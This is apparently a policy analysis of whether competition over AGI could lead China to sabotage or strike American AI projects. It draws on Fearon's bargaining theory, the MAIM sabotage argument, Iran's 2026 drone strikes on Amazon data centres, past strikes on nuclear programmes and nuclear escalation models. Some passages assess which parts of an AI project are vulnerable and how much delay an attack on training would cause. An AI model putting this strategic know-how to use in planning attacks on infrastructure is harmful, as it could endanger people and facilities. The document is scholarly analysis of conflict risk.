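*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's theory but is more pessimistic, finding a significant risk of war in the lead-up to one state developing superintelligence. The theory is compatible with either estimate because it doesn't predict how large or lasting the shift in power would be.

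Much therefore depends on what leaders expect. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. RAND found signs of this effect in exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises concerned American decisions, but Chinese officials who thought time was short might also bypass the people most likely to urge caution.

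### How quickly would power shift?

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through many small steps instead of a few large ones, and at different times in different fields. In biology and strategic decision making, for instance, cause and effect are too tangled for even a very intelligent system to produce results easily. In other fields, people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture products, which can take years. He also expects developers to need new training methods, which would make progress even more uneven. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state became able to dominate the other.

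Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change this, and that leaders might act rashly even if they only believed one was near. But he thinks they will see that progress is gradual, and that this will calm them. In the worked example, the case closest to his view is the five-year decline, where attacking is not worthwhile if the stronger state makes large enough concessions.

The shift could happen faster if AI speeds up its own development. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes one way this could happen. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Once it is trained, a company could run many copies at once, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. If these worked on AI research, they could greatly accelerate progress. Bengio reports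 that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years, though he stresses that nothing guarantees this.

Mazarr and Bengio disagree mainly about what limits progress. If the main limit is the number of capable researchers, automated researchers could remove it almost at once. They would help much less if the main limit is experiments, factories or the habits of large organisations. Both could be right, since AI might improve itself in months and still take years to change an army.

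Fearon, whose theory explains why a sudden shift in power could cause war, doubts that AGI would produce such a shift. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that there will almost always be a delay between an AGI's ideas and their military use. He adds that the most important military effect may come from using AGI to make a defence industry far more productive, which would depend more on government and society than on the AGI. Mueller similarly assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, writes that private companies' decisions already change the competitive balance in developing and deploying AI within weeks or months, and he expects the pace to increase. But that balance can change much faster than the balance between two armies.

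Cyberattacks are the main exception to the slow pace of military change, because an attacker can use a new ability without building a factory first. If a new model could reliably break into networks that its predecessor could not, the balance in cyberspace could shift within months. That would fit Mazarr's claim that progress will be uneven, since better cyberattacks would not give a country a bigger navy.

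Fearon also treats cyberattacks as a possible exception. He writes that if only one side's AGI could find the other's intrusions and disable the other's military communications, that side's conventional forces might gain a great advantage, at least in the short run. He is unsure whether this is realistic and expects AGI to strengthen cyber defence too.

### How long would a lead last?

A sudden lead may not last. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the best American public models by some months. Because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, other Chinese developers can build on each advance.

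If China could always match an American advance within a year, its position would resemble the one-year decline in the table, and it would have much less reason to attack than if the advance were permanent. But the lag between public models understates the American lead, because the top American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. A lag of a few months would also matter more if AI began to improve itself, because the leader might make as much progress in those months as it had previously made in years.

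Chinese companies can catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American AI companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models. Distillation lets a follower benefit from a leader's work without stealing the weights of the leader's model.

Distillation works only if the follower can query the stronger model. An American company could prevent it by keeping a breakthrough secret, but it would give up most of the income from selling access. The US government might order such secrecy if it thought the model dangerous enough. China would then have to steal the weights or repeat the research.

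Even a perfect copy of the model would not make China equal to the United States, because copying a model does not provide the data centres to run it. China has far fewer advanced chips, so it could run fewer automated researchers, hackers or engineers at once. Copying could therefore close the gap in what the best model can do more quickly than the gap in how much work each country's models can do. The second gap may matter more for a decision about war.

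Some analysts think the quality of the best model will matter less than how widely a country uses AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes a marathon to spread AI through national economies rather than a sprint to AGI. A later RAND paper, which divides the contest into five races, adds that a country that loses the initial sprint could still outperform the winner if it managed the risks of AI better. Countries that lead early might suffer serious accidents that others learn to avoid. Leaders in Beijing who accepted this view would see a rival's breakthrough as a setback China could recover from.

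### Why lost land is different

A country that loses land has to retake it to get it back. If India had kept its new posts in 1962, China could not have regained the ground by studying how India had built them. In the Paracel Islands, China gave way to South Vietnam in 1959 and restored its position only in 1974, by force. But in AI, China could catch up without taking anything from the United States, because both countries can have the same model at once.

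Losing land can also weaken a state's ability to defend what remains. Fearon points out that territory is often a source of military power, and gives the Golan Heights as an example of land whose transfer could greatly change one side's later bargaining power. A government may therefore fight over a small piece of land because it expects the loss to lead to larger demands. AI could have a similar effect if each generation of models helped its owner build the next one sooner. The gap between rivals would then grow by itself, which a gap in territory ordinarily does not do.

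AI is easy to copy, which also offers a way to reduce the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains whenever one of them acquired territory. Unlike a state that hands over land, the United States could give China access to an advanced model and keep using it, though it would lose much of its lead.

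Washington would be reluctant to arm its main rival in this way, and Beijing might suspect that the Americans were holding back something better. Mazarr proposes a more modest start, in which both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and the United States shows restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. Fearon's theory suggests that even a sincere American promise might not survive a large shift in the balance of power.

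A short American lead could also have permanent effects. If the United States had far better cyber weapons for a year, it might cripple China's AI industry or force China to accept limits on its chips. China would then lose more than a year, because it would be starting again from a weaker position. The damage would be lasting, like that from losing a mountain pass, and Chinese leaders who expected it would find little comfort in how quickly their companies usually catch up.

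## What would there be to attack, and would it work?

In its border wars, China could usually see what force had achieved. In 1962 Chinese troops overran the Indian posts, drove the Indian army back and stopped after a month. India did not rebuild the posts it had lost in the west. China has held the Crescent Group in the Paracels since 1974. In Korea it pushed American-led forces away from its border. The invasion of Vietnam gained little land, but China could announce that it had taught Vietnam a lesson and withdraw.

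China could not seize an AI project as it could a ridge or an island. Its troops could not occupy a data centre in Tennessee, and even if they did, the owner could carry on elsewhere with a copy of the model. Force could only destroy things, which might delay the project or punish the country behind it. How much a delay would help Beijing depends on how quickly the Americans could replace what they had lost.

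### The parts of an AI project

| Part | Could an attacker destroy it? | Could the owner replace it? | Could an attacker seize it by force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes, with the chips inside | In months or years, if chips are available | Only by invading |
| Power supply | Yes | In weeks to years, depending on the damage | Only by invading |
| Chip factories | Yes, and there are few of them | Over several years | Only by invading, and perhaps not in working order |
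| Staff | Some of them | Slowly | Not in any useful way |
| Model weights | Only by reaching every copy | At once, from a backup | No, because a thief gets a copy and the owner keeps the original |
| Know-how | No | Yes, while enough of the staff remain | No, though spies can learn it |

Data centers are becoming larger and more concentrated. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describes planned campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. By comparison, Huawei's site in Horinger has 0.17 gigawatts for computing. Some of the new campuses will have their own power plants and transmission lines, and one in Utah would have its own gas pipeline. Nobody could hide such a site or replace it quickly.

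Chip factories are scarcer, but an attack on them would take effect slowly. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the loss of Taiwan's factories would hardly stop a breakthrough a few months away. It would do more to limit how widely Americans could use AI in later years.

The most important staff are also few. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. But they share what they know with colleagues and take it with them when they change jobs, and several American companies are working on similar models. An attacker who crippled one company would leave the others with most of the same knowledge.

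Attacking a data centre while a company is training a model there can interrupt the training. Once training is over, destroying the data centre does not destroy the model if the company has stored a copy of the weights elsewhere. Timing also matters in the law of war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if armed forces are using it or planning to use it, not just because someone once trained a military AI system there.

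### The argument for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are so easy to disrupt that no state could safely bid for dominance. A state would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, so it would sabotage the rival's project before the project succeeded. Each state knows the others would do this, so each holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already exists.

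Hendrycks and his co-authors describe sabotage that ranges from mild to severe. A state would start by spying on the project. It might then interfere covertly, so that the rival spent a fortune on a disappointing model without knowing why. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they still advise states to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

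The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it deters differently. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attacker, and the punishment is terrible whether or not it stops the attack. Most MAIM threats are to make a rival's project fail, so they deter only to the extent that the rival expects the sabotage to succeed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are unsure how long that expectation would last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They think mutual sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects well and easily disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, good enough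 to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but poor enough to let a rival government in.

MAIM could also be an accurate forecast and still be a bad thing to rely on. Delaney therefore separates the claim that it is the default outcome from the claim that it is desirable. Only the first claim is relevant to what China would do.

### Would sabotage do more than cause a delay?

Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. The United States may have too many data centres to hit, companies can spread their work among them, and the owners can rebuild whatever an attacker destroys.

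*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a saboteur would not need to bomb every site, because covert interference with one training run could waste the work of all the sites that took part. That is plausible, but past cyberattacks give reason for caution. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that no cyberattack has ever broadly disabled a society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. However, disrupting one company is a much smaller task than disabling a society, and AI may make attackers more capable than they were in that war.

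Dispersing the chips that train a model makes training harder, because they exchange data constantly. This is one reason companies build such large campuses, although Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Running a finished model is easier to disperse, because separate copies can work in separate places. If a breakthrough came from a large number of automated researchers, many of them could be spread over dozens of sites, and an attacker who destroyed a few sites would only reduce their number.

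How long an attack delays a training run depends on what survives. Suppose a run takes 100 days, and on day 60 an attack destroys 70 percent of the company's chips. If the company has saved its progress elsewhere, it has 40 days' work left, which takes about 133 days (40/0.3) on the remaining chips. It finishes on day 193, about three months late. If the saved progress is lost too, the company has to start again, which takes about 333 days (100/0.3), and it finishes almost ten months late. It could shorten either delay by taking over chips that normally serve its customers.

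In the simplified version of Fearon's model, even sabotage that did China little harm had to gain it about two years to be worthwhile, far longer than three months. But that calculation assumed that China would only enjoy its existing share of power during the delay. If China kept working, a three-month delay would halve a six-month American lead, though it would make little difference to a two-year one.

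In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, the American AI company Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls. Such a lead would make any single act of sabotage less useful to China but would also give China more to fear, so the net effect on the risk of an attack is unclear.

Sabotage would not have to end a project permanently for MAIM to work, because a government that expected to lose a costly project each time it neared its goal might prefer to negotiate. But the saboteur would have to be able to strike repeatedly, against an opponent that learned from each attack and might sabotage its projects in return. China would be at a disadvantage in such an exchange because it has far less computing power. If each side destroyed the same number of the other's chips, the ratio of American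 to Chinese computing power would rise.

### Iran's attack on Amazon

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres gave the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks commercial data centres. Just Security recounts that on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with Shahed 136 drones. Another drone hit near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, but it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site. The Intercept (2026) described the strikes as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

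Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are meant to keep working if another zone fails. The strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to an AWS statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. AWS reported structural damage and power failures, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

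Many customers recovered within days because they could move their services elsewhere. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again while the app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down. Other customers were recovering as they switched to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM restored its own website the same way and filled in missing data from copies it had kept.

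The damaged sites did much worse. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, it gave up on restoring some of the sites. Haranas reported that AWS could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline (*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

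A few drones had therefore put large commercial sites out of action for at least six months. There is much less evidence that the attacks helped Iran militarily. Iranian state television said they were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security found no public evidence that the attacks affected military operations, or that any of the armed forces involved had been using these centres. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on its own bases.

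The attack suggests that an AI project's data centres are fragile, but that the work done in them is less so. Like the customers that moved, a laboratory with backups could move its work too, but it would need far more chips than a delivery company does and might not find them. The American AI industry as a whole would have more room to adjust. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. Iran was also hitting sites just across the Gulf. To hit sites in Texas or Tennessee, China would have to send missiles or aircraft across an ocean, or work through agents and hackers.

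### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Nuclear programmes offer a longer record of attempts to stop a technology by destroying its facilities. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to completion. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path, but also prompted Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme, and international inspectors then found and dismantled facilities that bombing had missed.

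Iran's nuclear program has been attacked repeatedly. Around 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them within months. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed leading nuclear scientists, and American aircraft then struck the three most important sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

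Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency said they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the attack Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards inspectors could not verify where it was. The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute, and eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

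Strikes have sometimes been enough to stop a programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Syria's nuclear programme depended on a single plant and on help from North Korea, whereas the American AI industry has many sites, several competing companies and a great deal of money.

Iran's missing uranium resembles a set of model weights. Both are compact products of a huge industrial effort, and both can outlast the plant that made them. Weights are even harder to destroy because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. But an AI project may depend more on its surviving equipment. Iran's stockpile would keep for decades, while a stolen or rescued model loses its value as rivals build better ones.

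The effect on the victim's motives may matter more than the physical damage. After Israel's 1981 strike, Iraq's leaders became more determined and hid their work better. A Chinese attack could likewise turn a commercial race in the United States into a secret national project with emergency funding. Beijing would then face a more hostile programme and know less about it. Iraq and Iran were also far weaker than the states that attacked them, and neither had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

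### Hardening the target

In response to the Iranian strikes, the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For the United States, Frelinger and Mueller recommend a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which is meant to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and disruption, so that an adversary has less to gain by striking. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

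This advice conflicts with the logic of MAIM, under which peace depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's project. By that logic, a state that buries or disperses its data centres looks as if it is preparing to pull ahead. Under Rideout, peace depends on attacks being futile. Both could be right at different times, because a rival has little reason to attack a project that is already resilient but may be tempted to strike now if the project will become resilient next year.

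That temptation is close to the one Fravel describes in territorial disputes. But hardening would be gradual and would protect some parts of a project sooner than others. It would not protect a company against an employee who sold its secrets.

### What American planners would do

The clearest recent discussion of these options concerns an American attack on China. In the executive summary of *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, CNAS recommends only one step on intervention, which is that officials rehearse the decision. It does not call for strikes. It also recommends finding better ways to track the inputs to AGI and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

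Press accounts focused on military strikes, the most violent option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, as saying that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leading state's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He adds that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

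Some summaries don't distinguish between studying an option and recommending it. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the strikes as a proposal. Chinese officials who read only such accounts could conclude that Washington was closer to attacking than it was.

China would also have Stokes's options if it were behind, and theft would often suit it better than destruction, because a stolen model would help it catch up with the Americans and bombing a data centre would only slow them down. Sabotage could also make theft harder. A company that discovered hackers in its training systems would search its networks, change its security and question its staff, and China might lose the access it needed to copy the next model.

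## What do nuclear weapons change?

A Chinese attack on data centres in Texas or Tennessee would hit the homeland of a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. China did nothing like that in its four wars. But it twice fought a nuclear power, first when it had no nuclear weapons and later when it had only a few.

| War | China's nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons on the other side | Where China attacked |
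|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | None | Hundreds of American bombs | Korea |
| India, 1962 | None | None | Disputed parts of the Himalayas |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | A small force, with no missile that could reach Moscow | Thousands of Soviet warheads | A disputed river island |
| Vietnam, 1979 | A larger force, but tiny beside the Soviet one | None in Vietnam, tens of thousands in the Soviet Union, its ally | Northern Vietnam |

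In 1950 China attacked US forces in Korea, although the United States was the only country that had ever used nuclear weapons. China's alliance with the Soviet Union gave it some protection, but the Soviets had tested their first bomb only the year before and had very few. Mao had also played down the danger, calling the atom bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China*, he thought great powers could use such weapons to frighten others but not to decide a war. Both sides kept the fighting inside Korea. China called its soldiers volunteers, and the United States did not bomb Chinese territory.

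In these wars, an opponent's nuclear weapons did not stop China from fighting, but China fought nuclear powers only on or near its own borders and never attacked their industry at home. However, it had no means of reaching American factories in 1950 and little means of reaching most Soviet ones in 1969. It has those means now, so its past conduct doesn't show whether it would use them.

China's longer-term response to American nuclear weapons was to build its own. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, date Mao's decision to January 1955, during the first crisis over the islands off Taiwan. Mao knew China could hardly offset American nuclear strength, but believed even a few weapons would raise China's standing. The United States then had to decide whether to let China build them.

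### Why Washington did not strike China's nuclear sites

President Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb much as some Americans now worry about a Chinese AGI. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". The head of his arms control agency remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

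In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, gave the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China, ranging from sabotage and a naval blockade to air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open military force was unrealistic because China might retaliate, an attack would be hard to justify abroad, and Beijing might break any promise it made under pressure. He thought Soviet support could determine whether China backed down quickly or a wider war followed.

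In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". American officials and the Nationalists in Taiwan also discussed a commando raid.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a State Department study of October 1963 concluded that the bomb would be militarily useful to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's judgement that even long-range Chinese missiles would not remove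 the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The study also concluded that the United States would keep facing much the same problems in Asia, such as "relatively low-level border wars", and did not need a new policy.

Johnson then examined the case for an attack in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). The head of his office sent the paper to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, presenting it as the broad consensus of officials from several departments and the CIA. Burr and Richelson credit Johnson's work with easing the alarm that had prompted the search for military options and with showing how much the United States would lose politically if it acted without Moscow. Bundy was still tempted, and wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China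 Nuclear-Free*.

By September 1964 American intelligence expected a Chinese nuclear test soon. President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviets still refused to join an attack. His senior advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than start an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. American officials discussed force for some months afterwards, but by then the most senior of them would consider it only if China first attacked a neighbour.

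The test also showed that an attack based on American intelligence might have prioritized the wrong plant. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they had wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. American officials had photographed that plant too, but in 1963, when it was only months from making enough uranium for a weapon, they thought it was less than half the size it needed to be.

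This episode resembles an AI breakthrough more closely than any border war does, because a leading power was deciding whether to attack a rival's technology before it matured. The United States did not attack, even though it had an overwhelming military advantage and only a few sites to hit, and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American AI would have none of these advantages. But they might believe they had far more to lose by waiting. Johnson's superiors could accept a Chinese bomb because it would mainly protect China, whereas Beijing might expect the United States to use a superintelligence against China.

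### What Moscow threatened in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union raised the same possibility. On 18 August 1969, after months of border fighting, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. American intelligence heard that Moscow had also sounded out its Eastern European allies. In September a Soviet journalist with KGB links wrote in a London newspaper about a possible attack on China's test site.

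It is still uncertain how seriously Soviet leaders considered a strike, but they had good reasons not to try one. They could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and a surviving bomb might have hit a city in the Soviet Far East. They also risked a long war against the world's most populous country. The United States gave them no encouragement, and President Richard Nixon told his advisers that letting China be crushed would be against American interests.

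Moscow's hints, even if they were a bluff, may also have got it what it wanted without an attack. The two premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border talks began in October, although many Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack so much that they left the capital that month. Fravel counts the dispute as one that risked nuclear war, yet China had started it with a small ambush. Chinese leaders became more cautious once they saw the nuclear danger, but they had not seen it clearly enough beforehand to call off the ambush.

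### The two arsenals today

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The American stockpile is about six times as large, at roughly 3,700, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which the same researchers have since updated. About 1,342 more American warheads are retired and awaiting dismantling.

The difference in readiness is greater. The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China may have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces and stores the rest separately from their missiles. China's readiness is increasing. The Pentagon believes China has put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China is also building an early-warning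 system, which would let it fire before incoming missiles landed.

Such forecasts deserve some caution. In 1984 American military intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Even so, today's Chinese force could destroy many American cities, and the American force could do far more damage to China. A war between the two countries could do more harm to either side than all of China's wars since 1949 combined.

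### Adding escalation to the worked example

In the simplified version of Fearon's model, war cost China 2, which left out the danger of nuclear escalation. Let *e* be the chance that the war becomes nuclear, and suppose that nuclear war would cost China a further 100, ten times the value of holding the whole benefit for ever. War then costs 2 + 100*e*, and fighting now is worth

0.5 × 10 − (2 + 100*e*) = 3 − 100*e*.

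If the American breakthrough is certain to bring a large and lasting shift, waiting is still worth 1 to China, because it would not fight after the shift anyway. Attacking is therefore worse than waiting once *e* passes 2 percent. At 2 percent, the losses from war reach 4, the limit above which attacking was never the better choice in the earlier calculation.

The 2 percent comes from the numbers chosen, and other numbers give very different answers.

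| What changes in the example | Chance of nuclear war above which attack stops paying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 percent |
| Nuclear war costs 20 instead of 100 | 10 percent |
| Nuclear war costs 1,000 | 0.2 percent |
| The shift has only a 50 percent chance of being real | About 1.2 percent |
| American domination is worth −5 to China instead of 0, whether it submits or loses a war | 4 percent |
| American domination is worth −50 | 22 percent |

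The last row is the most worrying. Leaders who thought foreign domination was half as bad as nuclear war could accept a one-in-five chance of such a war. Most governments have behaved as if they valued survival more than those leaders would, but none has faced this choice over AI.

Nobody can measure *e* either. A conventional attack on a nuclear power's territory does not automatically lead to nuclear war. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, according to Kristensen and Korda, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Russia. If China bombed American data centres in peacetime, Washington would have to decide within hours whether a larger attack was coming.

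Sabotage would carry a lower risk, though not a negligible one. In the earlier calculation, sabotage that caused China a loss of 0.5 had to delay a breakthrough by two years to be worthwhile. Even a half-percent chance of nuclear war would add another 0.5 to that loss and raise the necessary delay to three years.

### What China could keep after a breakthrough

Nuclear weapons also change the value of waiting. The example assumes that after an American breakthrough China could no longer win a war and so would be left with nothing. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons can be unable to win a war and still not lose everything. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, but no one can safely invade it.

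Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about what is at stake may win even if it is weaker. A China far behind in AI could still take such risks over its territory or the survival of its government. It would be less likely to succeed in disputes that mattered as much to Washington as to Beijing.

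This makes waiting more attractive. Suppose China's nuclear force guaranteed it a share *x* of the yearly benefit whatever happened in AI. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 9*x*, while fighting at once would be worth 3 if it carried no risk of escalation. China would do better to wait if its guaranteed share were a little over a fifth. On these numbers, nuclear weapons could remove China's reason to attack even if they didn't make attacking more dangerous.

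Both effects depend on China's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it could still use after a first attack. If an American AI could find and destroy that force, China would again face the closing window of the original example, with far more to lose.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Some authors think AI could prevent a country from retaliating with its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defence that stops every missile. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described a third possibility, in which an attacker disables the communications that carry a launch order, so that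 the weapons survive but nobody can fire them.

Mobile launchers are probably the easiest of these targets for AI to find. The United States already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and picking out a missile truck from a huge number of images is the kind of task machine learning does well. Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and a defender can confuse listeners by playing recordings of a submarine underwater.

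Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If it destroyed 95 percent of China's present warheads, 31 would survive.

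The defender could also respond by building decoys, keeping its command systems off any network, and choosing launch times or routes by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict from outside. Fearon points out that a state threatened by a perfect missile shield could get around it by using underwater drones or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Much of this would be dangerous, but it would not require AGI.

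Fearon's argument applies to a state that has arranged its nuclear forces well, and China has not fully done so. If it still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage when a crisis begins, an attacker might have fewer places to hit than one would expect from the size of the arsenal. China could reduce this weakness by moving warheads onto missiles and sending more submarines to sea. These steps would do China much less harm than attacking the United States, though they would also give commanders more weapons that they could use by mistake.

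The disagreement is therefore partly about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think danger would arise if AI improved faster than the threatened state could adapt. Filling an ocean with new sensors would take years and be visible, so China could respond in time. Better software for analyzing images the United States already had might be ready quickly and leave nothing for China to see. Even then, an American president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on a system that nobody could test. Fearon thinks such a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

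China could have that fear even if the United States could not actually disarm it. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons might feel an "imperative to strike first". Hype or bad intelligence could lead Chinese leaders to believe this. Cyberattacks might make the problem worse or better. The *Triple Risk* paper warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already crippled its systems. Fearon thinks that if both sides suspected their own systems had been hacked, they might trust complicated war plans less and be slower to start a war.

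### What the Cuban missile crisis adds

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would fight a preventive war over AI. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop a company from training a model, which looks harmless compared with an army preparing to invade. The attack might also fail to destroy the AI programme.

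They still don't rule out war, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. They think a government might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The Cuban missile crisis is a relevant precedent, but it shows only that a leader may accept a serious risk of nuclear war, not that he would attack. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites, the option that would have raised that risk most, and several of his military chiefs favored it. He chose a naval blockade instead, which left Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

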